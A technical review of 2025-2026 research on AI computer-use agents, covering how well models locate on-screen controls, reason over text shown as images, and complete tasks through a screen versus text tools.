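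When the test came out, the best model, OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9%. It found 28.1% of controls with text labels but only 4.0% of icons without them. GPT-4o, then a leading general model, scored 0.8%. Li, Meng and colleagues thought icons were harder partly because those in professional programs have special meanings that rarely appear on the web, where models get most of their training data.

By November 2026 the scores were far higher. *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Phoulady, 2026) reports 85.33%, or 1,349 correct answers, which put its system at the top of the official leaderboard. It also cites a score of 92.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from outside the leaderboard.

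### What raised the scores

Part of the gain came from training on interfaces. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compares three models that share the same 7-billion-parameter base. The base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, has a published ScreenSpot-Pro score of 27.6%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which was trained further on roughly 50 billion tokens of interface data, scores 42.0%. GTA1-7B, which adds reinforcement learning with a reward for correct clicks, scores 50.1%.

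Training examples for finding controls are easy to generate automatically because the software that draws a page computes the position of everything on it. To make an example, a program opens a saved web page in a browser and reads an element's text, type and position from the page's code. It fills in a template such as "Click on 'Submit' button", takes a screenshot, and stores it with the instruction and position. The program can then restyle the page or change its zoom to make another example. Training UI-TARS involved 18.4 million labelled elements, far more than would be practical to label by hand.

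Cropping needs no training. In the simplest version, the model picks a point on the full screenshot, a program cuts out a 1024 by 1024 pixel region around it, and the model looks for the target again in the crop. The program then converts the answer back to full-screen coordinates. This raised OS-Atlas-7B's accuracy from 18.9% to 40.2%. A 512 by 512 pixel crop raised it to only 25.1%, since a small crop can leave out the surroundings that identify a control.

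The method also fails if the first guess is too far off. In the file-deletion example, the model's second look led it to choose a tab in a code editor behind the file window. Li, Meng and colleagues reduced such failures by having GPT-4o suggest where to look, which brought the score to 48.1%. GPT-4o could hardly locate anything itself, but it could infer where a delete button was likely to be.

Cropping still helps much stronger models. Indeed-UI-32B, the main model in GroundCascade, scored 73.69% from the full screenshot and 82.67% after a second look at an enlarged crop. The second look corrected 184 wrong answers but made 42 right ones wrong. Phoulady and Phoulady therefore have the system compare the two answers and click if they differ by no more than 1% of the screen's width and height. Otherwise, it runs a second, smaller model, and if the two models still disagree, it makes one more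 prediction from a wider crop.

Zooming in also helps models find icons. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) reports that a zooming method raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on icons in office programs from 35.8% to 67.9%. Zooming can't teach a model what an icon means, so some of the errors must have come from the icons' small size.

Reinforcement learning was the other source of improvement. The obvious reward is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, but a model that misses by one pixel then learns no more than a model that misses by a thousand. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, rewarded near misses as well. Their model answers with a box, and the main part of the reward depends on how far the centre of this box is from the centre of the target:

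point reward = exp(−½ [(Δx/σx)² + (Δy/σy)²])

Here Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the two centres, and σx and σy are half the target's width and half its height, so the same error lowers the reward less for a large button than for a small icon. A second part, the coverage reward, measures how much two bell-shaped distributions overlap, one centred on the predicted box and one on the target. If the boxes are the same size, the coverage reward is the fourth root of the point reward, so it falls more slowly with distance. It also falls if the predicted box is too large or too small. The total reward is the sum of the point and coverage rewards.

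For a button 40 pixels wide and a predicted box of the right size, a horizontal error has these effects:

| Error | Hit-or-miss reward | Point reward | Coverage reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 pixels | 1 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.85 |
| 25 pixels | 0 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 1.28 |
| 40 pixels | 0 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 100 pixels | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In training, the model makes eight attempts at each instruction. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of the eight from each attempt's reward, divides by their standard deviation, and makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. When all eight miss, a hit-or-miss reward scores them all the same, so there is nothing to reinforce, while the graded reward still favours the closest attempt. Dividing by the standard deviation lets even small differences between distant misses affect training.

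On ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected version of the older test, the model trained with the graded reward scored 93.3%, compared with 87.4% for the best hit-or-miss reward. The base model's published score was 88.8%, so hit-or-miss training may not have helped. On ScreenSpot-Pro, training with the graded reward raised the model's score from 26.8% to 47.5%. But SE-GUI-7B, which was trained with a different distance-based reward, scored 47.3%, so the exact formula may matter less than giving some credit for getting close.

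These are all improvements of the kind Douglas had in mind. They use the same sort of network with more examples, a closer view of the screen or a better reward, and they multiplied the scores of open models in under two years. The gains are strong evidence that localisation improves with further work, at least on average.

### Moving the same icon around the screen

ScreenSpot-Pro shows each target in only one place, so its average doesn't measure whether a model would still find the target somewhere else. *SCREENHAYSTACK* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. It used ten screenshots of 3360 by 1924 pixels and inserted a target in one of three styles: a plain icon, an icon with a text label, or an icon with text inside it. Each target was moved through a 40 by 40 grid, with cells of about 84 by 48 pixels. This made 48,000 trials per model, or 30 per cell.

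The researchers count a cell as part of a blind zone if the model hits fewer than 80% of the targets there. The table gives their results for five open models. The overall accuracy and the accuracy outside the blind zones are calculated from their published figures.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Share of cells in blind zones | Accuracy in blind zones | Accuracy in other cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
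| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92% | 8% | 71% | 94% |
| UI-Venus-Ground-7B | 86% | 22% | 47% | 97% |
| GTA1-7B | 79% | 46% | 67% | 90% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 73% | 63% | 65% | 88% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61% | 46% | 19% | 96% |

The most striking case is the largest Qwen model, which finds nearly every target in half of the screen but misses four out of five in the rest, with a weak band near the middle. A larger model in the same family doesn't necessarily have smaller blind zones.

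The size of a blind zone is a less reliable measure than it looks, because chance alone puts some cells below the threshold. With only 30 trials per cell, a model whose true hit rate was 79% in every cell would still score below 80% in about 45% of them. Chance could therefore explain most of GTA1's 46% and UI-TARS's 63%, but not the large gap for Qwen3-VL-32B.

A further experiment shows that a target's position on the screen affects accuracy for GTA1 and UI-TARS too. Li, Sun and colleagues took real examples from ScreenSpot-Pro and marked the fifth of the grid where each model did worst. They then shifted whole screenshots so that whatever left one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. Moving a target into the marked region lowered accuracy by 17.6 percentage points on average, with drops of 30.2 for GTA1 and 28.8 for UI-TARS. Moving a target out raised accuracy by 8.1 points. Shifts that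 kept the target on the same side of the boundary changed accuracy by less than one point on average, so the strange appearance of a shifted screenshot can't explain the effect.

One likely cause is uneven training data, since menus and toolbars take up the same parts of most screens. The researchers couldn't inspect the five models' training data, so they trained models on artificial examples with deliberate gaps. Qwen3-VL-8B scored about 95% when the gap depended only on a target's horizontal position or only on its vertical position. When the gap depended on both, the score fell to 77.4%, and adding examples in the missing region raised it to 94.1%.

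The same remedy helped less with ordinary training data. After training on about 101,000 interface examples, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.45% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Adding copies with the target moved to random places raised the score to 60.38%, and moving targets into the blind zones raised it to 61.47%.

Li, Sun and colleagues also looked at whether the model's design causes the blind zones. If the boundaries between image tokens were the cause, targets near a boundary should be harder to hit. Qwen3-VL-8B hit 49.0% of targets near a boundary and 54.1% of those elsewhere, but the 32-billion-parameter version showed no such drop. A constant error in writing coordinates should make the misses point in the same direction, but they were more scattered inside the blind zones than outside. Image resizing and the way a model encodes positions remain possible causes. The study covers only open models of modest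 size, so we don't know whether GPT-6 Astra has blind zones.

### Changing the page or the wording

Users zoom their browsers, and websites change their layouts. To see how much this matters, Wang, Sikka and colleagues made four versions of each of 390 steps from saved web pages: the original, one with new styling and shuffled buttons, one at 70% zoom, and one with smaller text. Each version had two instructions. One named the target, as in "Click on 'Submit' button", and the other gave its position relative to something else, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'".

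Changing the wording reduced accuracy the most. On the original pages, GTA1 fell from 92.8% to 65.8%, the base model from 86.9% to 45.0%, and UI-TARS from 91.0% to 35.0%. An agent can often avoid the problem by naming the control, but a name isn't enough when every row of a table has its own "Delete" button.

UI-TARS had far more interface training than the base model. It did better when the instruction named the target but worse when the instruction described a position, so more training on the usual kind of example apparently doesn't teach a model to find a control by its position and may even make it worse at this. GTA1's higher score suggests that training can restore the skill. UI-TARS's gap also narrowed from 63 points to 49 when it reasoned in text first, so the image tokens contained at least some of the information it needed.

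Zooming out to 70% lowered the three models' accuracy by between 3 and 8 points. Some clicked where the target had been at the original size, as though they had memorised its position. The new styling made little difference to average accuracy, but it changed 698 of 4,680 outcomes (about one in seven), turning 378 hits into misses and 320 misses into hits. A company that checked only the average after a redesign would miss most of this change.

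The researchers then trained UI-TARS on up to 25,000 altered pages, and it got worse. But they adjusted only 0.042% of the model's parameters, so we can infer little from this about what fuller training could do.

Models do worse when they see a screen through a camera. *GlassGround* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested them on screenshots displayed on phones and photographed with four head-worn devices in different lighting. Ten open models averaged 94.8% on the original screenshots and 48.5% on the photographs. Claude Sonnet 5.5, tested on a subset, fell from 97.2% to 70.3%. A desktop agent avoids this problem because it takes its own clean screenshots, but the results show that vision in general is not a solved problem.

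### Thirty clicks in a row

If each click in a task succeeds independently with probability p, then n clicks all succeed with probability pⁿ. At 95% accuracy per click, 30 clicks all succeed only 21% of the time, and at 99% they all succeed 74% of the time. GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, so if every click were as hard as the ones in that benchmark, it would get all 30 right about 10% of the time. Most clicks in ordinary work are easier.

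These figures, like the earlier ones for 50 clicks, leave out retries. Suppose the agent notices 80% of its misses in the next screenshot and retries each of those once, with the same accuracy as the first attempt. At 95% accuracy, each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988.

| Accuracy per click | 30 clicks without a miss | With one retry after a noticed miss |
|---|---|---|
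| 92.7% | 10% | 56% |
| 95% | 21% | 70% |
| 99% | 74% | 94% |

The figures in the retry column are optimistic, because a control that a model missed once is probably a hard one. The *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* also uses greedy decoding, in which a model always takes its most probable token, so asking again about the same picture would produce the same wrong answer.

GroundCascade gives a rough measure of how much a different view helps. Comparing the full-screen and enlarged answers flagged 157 of the main model's 274 errors, along with 233 correct answers. The later steps corrected 61 of the 157 errors and made 19 correct answers wrong. If the new attempts had been independent and as accurate as the first, they would have corrected about 130 of the 157. An agent that has already clicked has more information than this system, because it can see what the click did. But the click may also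 have sent an email or deleted a file, which a second attempt can't undo.

The simple calculation can also be too pessimistic when errors cluster. Suppose a model never misses in nine programs and misses half the time in a tenth. If the programs are equally common, its average accuracy is 95%. If each task also stays in one program, the model completes 90% of tasks without a miss, rather than the 21% that the simple calculation gives. But it would be useless to someone who works mostly in the tenth program.

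Douglas is right that models can locate controls on a screen, and their high average accuracy shows it, but that average doesn't show that they can do so reliably everywhere. To rely on an agent, a developer would have to measure its accuracy in the programs, window layouts and screen regions where it will work, and give it a way to check any click it can't undo.

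## The same question put in words and in a picture

An agent that can find every button still has to work out what the figures, messages and settings on a screen imply. Douglas's third premise, that models can reason over difficult concepts, applies here only if that reasoning also works on image tokens, and most of the evidence for the premise comes from text. Researchers can test this by taking a problem that a model solves as text and giving it the same text as an image.

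### The same equations by two routes

For one such test, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) generated new systems of equations, which no model could have memorised. The equations use only digits and the letters A to E, so they are easy to read (*Same Content, Different Answers*). In an invented example of the same type, the model is given 2A + B = 11 and A + 3B = 13 and asked for B.

As text, the question is a couple of dozen tokens long. A model will usually write out its steps. The first equation gives B = 11 − 2A, the second then becomes A + 33 − 6A = 13, so A = 4 and B = 3. Each line it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it only has to compute one small step at a time.

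The problem takes 1,196 image tokens on a current Claude model when it is given as a picture of 1280 by 720 pixels, and nearly all of those tokens cover blank canvas. The model can start by copying the equations into its answer, which gives it the text it needs to continue as before. If it answers immediately instead, it has to do the whole calculation before it writes the first digit.

The model might answer wrongly because it misread 11 as 17 and got B = 1.8, or it might read everything correctly and still answer 2. To find out which happened, researchers ask the model to transcribe the picture in a separate request. They can also give it the transcription as a new text problem.

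Van Sprang and colleagues counted only questions that the model had transcribed correctly. On the equations, two small commercial models from 2025 scored about the same with text and with pictures. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 96.7% with text and 97.3% with pictures, and GPT-5-mini scored 98.7% and 97.3%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model, fell from 87.2% with text to 75.2% with pictures. The much weaker InternVL3-2B improved from 14.0% with text to 33.3% with pictures.

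A model can have the same average score in each format and still answer some questions differently. Haiku gave the same answer in all formats, including one that mixed text and picture, for only 92% of the equations, so its few errors mostly fell on different problems in each format. But rewording a text question can also change a model's answer, so some of the other 8% may have nothing to do with vision.

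### How large the gap is

Two larger experiments used existing tests. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models school arithmetic (GSM8K), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and several other tests, both as text and as images of black letters on a white canvas. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (Lau, Nguyen and Low, 2026) did the same with GPQA and MATH-500, which has 500 harder mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

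| Model and test | Text | Picture | Model's own transcription | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GSM8K | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 | Sun and colleagues |
| InternVL3-8B, GSM8K | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 | Sun and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MATH-500 | 75.5 | 70.9 | 76.4 | Lau and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2, GPQA | 81.3 | 80.1 | 80.6 | Sun and colleagues |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash, GPQA | 82.0 | 77.8 | – | Lau and colleagues |
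| Gemma4-31B, GPQA | 76.1 | 66.0 | – | Lau and colleagues |

Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points on school arithmetic when the questions were shown as pictures, but only 5 on much harder mathematics. The model probably skipped its working, since bad reasoning over pictures should have hurt the harder problems more. Across the tests by Sun and colleagues, it wrote an average of 618 characters in reply to text and 32 in reply to a picture. Lau and colleagues told the model to reason in both conditions, and they report that differences in length don't explain the remaining gap. Skipped working therefore seems to cause most of the very large gaps, while a gap of a few points remains even when the model does reason.

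Small changes in the set-up can affect a model's score more than putting the question in a picture does. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% on school arithmetic when the picture contained both the problem and the instructions, but only 4.5% when the instructions came as text beside the picture. InternVL3-8B scored ten points higher working from its own transcription than from the original text, although a transcription can't contain more information than the original. Any single figure for the gap between text and picture scores therefore depends on the prompt used.

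Results on real documents are mixed. On questions about scientific articles, GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% from text and 77.3% from images of the PDF pages, but on questions about Wikipedia pages it scored 97.5% from text and only 71.7% from images. Sun and colleagues think models do well on PDF pages because they saw many of them in training. A screenshot of a busy program looks more like these documents than like black letters on a blank background, so experiments with such plain images may not predict performance on screens very well.

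### Misreading and faulty reasoning

Lau and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL-8B's answers to the 500 MATH-500 pictures with its transcriptions of them. The model got 144 problems wrong, and it had transcribed 133 of those, or 92%, correctly. The researchers take this as evidence that reading isn't the main difficulty. But the figure overstates their case, because the model also gets about 122 of the 500 wrong when they are given as text, so most of the 133 are probably just hard problems.

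The model made about 22 more errors when the problems were shown as pictures than when they were given as text. It misread 16 problems and got 11 of them wrong, about 7 more than its error rate on text would predict. Misreading could explain roughly a third of the added errors, and the other 15 or so occurred on problems that the model transcribed correctly. The true share may be lower, because the model did as well from its own transcriptions as from the original text. It may also be higher, because the model may have transcribed a picture correctly in one request but misread it while solving the problem in another.

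Sun and colleagues sorted 4,195 errors by type, with GPT-5.2 proposing the labels and people reviewing them. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the errors on text and 16.7% of those on pictures, while the shares of reasoning errors and factual errors hardly changed. They conclude that pictures don't impair a model's knowledge or logic. But the total number of errors was higher on pictures, so an unchanged share still means more reasoning errors. The difference in answer length is better evidence for their explanation.

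### Closing the gap by training

Sun and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no new data from people. The model solves arithmetic problems as text, and the researchers keep the solutions that reach the right answer. They then pair each solution with a picture of its problem and train the model to produce the same written steps from the picture. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on pictures rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, close to its score on text. In a variant of the experiment, keeping the wrong solutions as well lowered the score by only about a point, so the model was probably learning to write out its working more than learning arithmetic.

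Training only the language model and leaving the vision encoder unchanged was enough to reach 92.7%, so the encoder must have been delivering nearly all the information the model needed. Training InternVL3-8B on arithmetic alone also raised its score on pictures of general-knowledge questions from 33.9% to 68.0%.

Lau and colleagues concentrated on problems that a model solves when given text but gets wrong when given a picture, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers from the picture. They report gains on charts and geometric diagrams too, although the training pictures showed only text. A simpler version, in which a small model imitated worked solutions, generalized less well. It raised the score on pictures of MATH-500 problems from 37.3% to 43.9%, close to the 45.1% for text, but lowered the score on a test of geometric diagrams by 1.9 points.

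Pixels don't seem to be an obstacle in themselves. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) reports that existing image and video generators can't reason over text drawn on their canvas unless a text component supplies the answer, and that further training hardly helps. But the paper's own models, trained from scratch on pixels alone, did learn to reason this way, and did much better when they drew intermediate steps frame by frame. Some developers now train on text and images together from the start. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on an open Chinese model, describes this approach, which its developers say improves both.

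This evidence supports Douglas more than it supports his critics. The gap is real, but known methods shrink it, sometimes with little effort. But the evidence is much better for pictures of text than for other pictures.

### Information that goes unused

A model can fail on a picture because the encoder lost a detail or because the language model didn't use it. Further training of the language model can fix only the second problem. Researchers try to distinguish the two with probes, small classifiers that predict one property, such as the colour of a traffic light, from a model's internal vectors. If the light is red and a probe detects this but the whole model answers "green", the information was present and the model didn't use it.

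There is good evidence that this happens. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) describes 2025 research in which readings taken directly from the encoder beat the full model on tasks that depend on vision. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) examined the image tokens inside the language model and found unused visual information in all four of its tasks. These findings are consistent with GUI-Actor's success at locating controls with an unchanged model.

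Probes can mislead, though, because a classifier may learn to guess from context that a traffic light is red. *Seen but Unsaid* therefore warns that researchers should also remove the image and check that the probe's reading disappears. Because probes are imperfect, *Encoded but Unused* (2026) estimates a range instead of a single figure. It finds that the split between details never encoded and details encoded but not used depends heavily on the model and the property. Helping the model use its visual information corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found the relevant detail as when it had not.

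*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) argues that the language model's layers can make up for poor features from the image encoder. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) examines tasks on which Qwen and Pixtral models do better with a picture than with an equivalent text, because they don't apply what they learned from images to words. A model can therefore have an ability in either format that it fails to use in the other.

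### Concepts shared by words and pictures

Reasoning should transfer more easily if a word and a picture of the same thing activate the same internal features. Researchers often look for such features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. An entry may correspond to something recognisable, such as clocks.

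*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) asked LLaVA, an open model, "What is a clock?" and separately had it describe a picture of a clock without giving it the word. Similar features were active in both cases for nearly every kind of object examined. But the researchers took the features for the picture from LLaVA's response, when the model was already writing about a clock, and that alone could produce much of the overlap. They call the result qualitative and say it needs further validation.

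Studies of models that place images and captions in one space differ on how many features respond to both. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) found that most features respond almost entirely to either images or text. Image features and text features that respond to related content form pairs, which the paper calls bridges. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) extracted features from models of this kind with a different method and found many that respond to both. How much sharing a study finds evidently depends in part on the extraction method.

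Van Sprang and colleagues link similarity to performance more directly. In the models they tested, the text and picture versions of a question produced more similar vectors than unrelated questions did, and models with a larger difference gave more consistent answers. We would expect this if the models used shared concepts, but more capable models may simply do better on both measures. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) adds that comparing whole vectors doesn't separate the parts that carry the answer from the parts that don't.

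### Long texts in few image tokens

Some researchers treat images as a more efficient way to give a model text. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) describes a model that recovers more than ten text tokens from each image token. Van Sprang and colleagues put its accuracy at 97% at a ratio of ten to one. If an image can hold a page of text in a tenth as many tokens, image tokens are unlikely to be a poor medium for words. The DeepSeek team says that reading text back is not enough to validate the idea, since a model also has to use what it reads.

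In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this accuracy came from the picture. When they corrupted sentences and words so that the context no longer helped to predict the next word, accuracy fell from about 90% to 20%. Older systems that read text in separate stages lost much less accuracy. The model also failed completely at around 10,000 text tokens.

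A model that fills in blurred words from context will do well on a novel and badly on an invoice number, a licence key or the contents of cell C1. But this result applies to extreme compression, and ordinary screenshots are compressed far less. To reach ten text tokens per image token on a current Claude model, a 1920 by 1080 screenshot would have to show about 27,000 tokens of text, which is more than could fit legibly.

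### Puzzles for children

Some questions are hard to put into words. In 2024, *Vision language models are blind* reported that leading models often couldn't tell whether two circles overlapped. In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a broader test from children's textbooks and tests of visual development. They chose about a hundred sample pictures, searched the web for similar ones, and discarded any that relied on reading or cultural knowledge. Two experts had to agree on each answer. The 388 remaining questions test whether a model can spot small differences, follow lines, judge three-dimensional shapes and complete patterns.

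Adults scored 94.1%, while the best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, roughly 20 points behind six-year-olds in a small pilot study. Following a line through a tangle was especially hard for the models. Adults scored 89.5% on this task, GPT-5.2 scored 31.6%, and Gemini scored 13.2%. Models tended to lose the line where it crossed another. A person can solve such a puzzle by tracing the line with a finger, without using words, while a model has to turn the puzzle into coordinates or a description.

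Scores have since risen sharply, but under different test conditions. In July 2026, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, published a table of results for models that could run Python while they answered (Kimi, 2026). With Python, a model can enlarge part of a picture, compare two regions pixel by pixel or trace a line by its colour. The table also includes results with and without Python on ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual questions, and results on PerceptionBench, the company's own test of elementary perception.

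| Model | BabyVision, with Python | ZeroBench, without | ZeroBench, with Python | PerceptionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5 | 23 | 46 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9 | 17 | 35 | 59.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 23 | 41 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6 | 22 | 41 | 55.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2 | 17 | 34 | 47.2 |

Fable 5 comes within four points of the adults on BabyVision, but we can't tell how much of the improvement since January comes from better vision. Using Python roughly doubled every model's score on ZeroBench, so it may account for much of the rise on BabyVision too. The PerceptionBench scores leave plenty of room for improvement, though Kimi gives no human score for comparison.

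An agent with a command line can run Python on its own screenshots, so the higher BabyVision scores apply to it, though this takes extra steps. An agent with only a mouse and keyboard depends on the model's unaided vision. It will never need to follow a tangled line to rename a spreadsheet column, but it might need to when checking a wiring diagram or reading a chart with a dozen crossing curves.

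## The same job done through a screen and through text

An agent with a command line can often avoid using the screen. Researchers measure how much the screen holds it back by giving it the same tasks through the screen and through text, then comparing the scores. A gap could mean that the model is bad at operating graphical interfaces, or that people have put far more work into text tools than into helping agents use screens. Changing one thing at a time helps separate these explanations. If a different model does well on the same screen, the interface wasn't the obstacle, and if the same model scores higher with new text tools, the improvement came from the tools.

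Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that coding came first because code has always been text, which suits models trained on text, and because programmers had already built the tools an agent needs. For example, when an agent changes a file, existing software can show a person exactly which lines changed, but somebody would have to build the equivalent for slides. Patel doubted that text was the whole reason, because models had also disappointed him on text-only jobs, such as picking clips from a transcript. Karpathy agreed that not all text is easy and said that code is more structured than prose.

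### Programming through a picture of the editor

*Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tests AI agents on coding without text tools. The agents work in Visual Studio Code, a code editor. At each step, they receive a screenshot and respond with clicks and keystrokes. The benchmark has about 5,400 problems in 15 sets and 14 programming languages. Thirteen sets come from existing coding tests. Aggarwal and Welleck wrote the other two, which cover editor settings and jobs such as debugging and renaming. They tested agents on 20 problems from each set, allowing up to 20 steps per problem.

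Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) did best of the ten models they tested on the screen alone. They also gave it text commands for editing files and running programs, with screenshots on request. Then they ran it in mini-swe-agent, a coding agent that works through text and receives any necessary pictures in its prompt. The table shows the average scores in percent.

| Type of problem | Screen only | Screen plus text commands | mini-swe-agent |
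|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing code | 14.3 | 53.5 | 49.4 |
| Writing code from pictures or data files | 37.3 | 57.8 | 60.3 |
| Databases, proofs and security puzzles | 6.7 | 43.9 | 40.0 |
| Editor settings and similar jobs | 40.0 | 38.3 | 37.5 |
| All 15 sets | 22.3 | 50.7 | 48.8 |

The gap is easiest to interpret on HumanEval, a set of short functions to complete. Sonnet 4 solved all of them with text commands but only 16.7% through the screen. Since it could write the functions, it must have lost those points while entering them into the file. The agents often put text in the wrong place or indented it wrongly, and then failed to fix the mistakes. Code editors commonly indent new lines automatically, so code typed with its own indentation can end up indented too far, which may explain some of these errors.

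There was almost no gap between screen and text on editor settings and similar jobs. Visual Studio Code stores its settings in text files, so a text agent can change an option without opening a menu. This fits Karpathy's explanation well, since the editor's developers had already made the settings available as text.

The limit of 20 steps favours the text agents, because one command can rewrite a whole file. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore repeated three sets of software bugs with a limit of 250 steps. Sonnet 4's average score rose from 6.7% to 18.3% using only the screen, and from 22.2% to 43.3% with text commands. All three set-ups scored 30% on the bugs that come with pictures, but each set has only 20 bugs, so each set-up solved only six.

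In the first version of their paper, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) wrote that computer-use agents could "approach or even surpass" specialised coding agents. The published version separates agents that can use text commands from those that have only the screen, and only the first group comes close to the specialised agents. The earlier claim is therefore not good evidence of how well agents work through a screen alone.

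### Two diagnoses

Aggarwal and Welleck blame weak localisation and poor use of the editor. To measure localisation, they checked 20 runs per model for a wrong click, a misread screen or an action on the wrong element. According to their appendix, 95% of GPT-4o's runs contained at least one such error, compared with 35% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20% for Sonnet 4. The main text attributes the 95% figure to Sonnet 4, which is probably a slip, since Sonnet 4 scored four times as high as GPT-4o. If the appendix is right, Sonnet 4 made these errors in only a fifth of its runs but still scored just 22%, so localisation can't be its main problem.

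Poor use of the editor seems to matter more. To rename something throughout a project, a programmer can select it, press F2 and type the new name. Claude completed one of four such tasks when left to choose its own method, and three of four when the prompt mentioned the rename feature. Although the sample is very small, it suggests that Claude could use the feature but tended not to without a reminder. Debugging and running code made up only 1.8% of Sonnet 4's use of the editor.

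In a further experiment, Aggarwal and Welleck turned some of the editor's functions into text commands, for example to search a project or look up a database's tables. Averaged over three models from 2024, the score for reproducing a web page was 23.5% with the screen alone, 48.1% with file and shell commands, and 79.5% with the extra functions. For charts, the scores were 2.7%, 25.3% and 61.6%.

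The extra commands for these two tasks returned pictures of the original and of the agent's own attempt. The models could evidently use these pictures, but they struggled to bring them up by clicking around the editor. Everything the commands did was also possible on the screen, so the gap reflects the models' lack of skill with the editor.

That skill was improving quickly. Between October 2024 and May 2025, successive Claude Sonnet models raised the screen-only score from 10.5% to about 22%, while the gap between the screen-only and text-command versions narrowed from 35 points to 28. The researchers also secretly blocked an action to see whether a model would notice. Gemini 1.5 Pro carried on as though the action had worked, but Sonnet 4 made this mistake in only one of five trials. These models are all old now, so the study doesn't measure today's gap.

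### Mac tasks with and without a command line

*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on more ordinary work. Its 676 tasks, such as adding a weekly meeting to a calendar or extracting a frame from a video, span 25 Mac applications. An agent has at most 50 steps per task, and a program checks the result.

The simplest set-up gives the model screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. AgentS3 can also run code and AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling Mac programs. It divides the work between components that plan, review, write code and locate controls. OpenClaw is a harness that supports all of these kinds of action and adds memory, web search and 53 ready-made recipes called skills. Many recipes explain how to use a command-line program for a given job. The Apple Notes recipe, for example, covers memo, a program that can create, edit and search notes without opening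 the app.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt.

| Model | Screen only | AgentS3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2 | 66.9 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.4 | 58.9 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.2 | 54.3 | 63.3 |

Most of Opus's jump from 39.2% to 73.7% must come from how that model handled the screen in this test, rather than from screen use in general, because GPT-5.4 used the same screens and gained only 2.3 points from OpenClaw. In the Reminders app, for example, Opus spent more than ten steps clicking on a text field that never became editable. All three models also shared one generic prompt for controlling the mouse and keyboard, which may have suited Opus badly.

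The screen-only agents could also use the command line by opening the Mac's Terminal and typing into it. (Agents use a similar shortcut on OSWorld, the desktop benchmark in the next section.) Opus scored 81.0% on multimedia tasks, many of which involve a Terminal command, but only 18.3% on office programs such as Notes and Pages.

In August 2026, a model built for computer use narrowed the gap further. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 69.2% on the same benchmark using only screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

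| Category | Opus 4.6, screen only | Qwen-CUA, screen only | Opus 4.6, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office programs | 18.3 | 72.8 | 70.1 |
| System | 40.9 | 72.7 | 43.2 |
| Internet | 50.0 | 62.0 | 80.6 |
| Development | 65.9 | 68.2 | 95.5 |
| Multimedia | 81.0 | 81.0 | 89.7 |
| Several programs together | 20.7 | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| All tasks | 39.2 | 69.2 | 73.7 |

On the system tasks, Qwen-CUA failed only 12 tasks, all in the Clock app, and the official checking program gave each of them zero. In office programs, Qwen-CUA did slightly better through the screen than Opus with OpenClaw. Opus kept a large lead in internet and development tasks, which include GitHub, email and terminal sessions. Programmers have long had good text tools for these tasks, so the remaining gap is largest where Karpathy's explanation predicts.

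This comparison isn't perfectly fair. Qwen-CUA's developers ran their own test on 30 physical Mac minis, while Fu and colleagues used virtual Macs with 4 GB of memory and no graphics hardware, which may have responded more slowly to clicks. The tasks were also public by then, so a developer could have prepared for them. Even so, a model solved more than two-thirds of the tasks through the screen, which makes it hard to argue that working through a screen rules out most of them.

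### How much the recipes explain

Fu and colleagues credit OpenClaw's lead mainly to its recipes. They compared tasks that a recipe covers with tasks that no recipe covers, leaving out unclear cases. These are the results for Opus.

| Tasks | Screen only | AgentS3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a recipe | 55.9 | 84.3 | 89.4 |
| Without a recipe | 16.2 | 48.8 | 45.6 |

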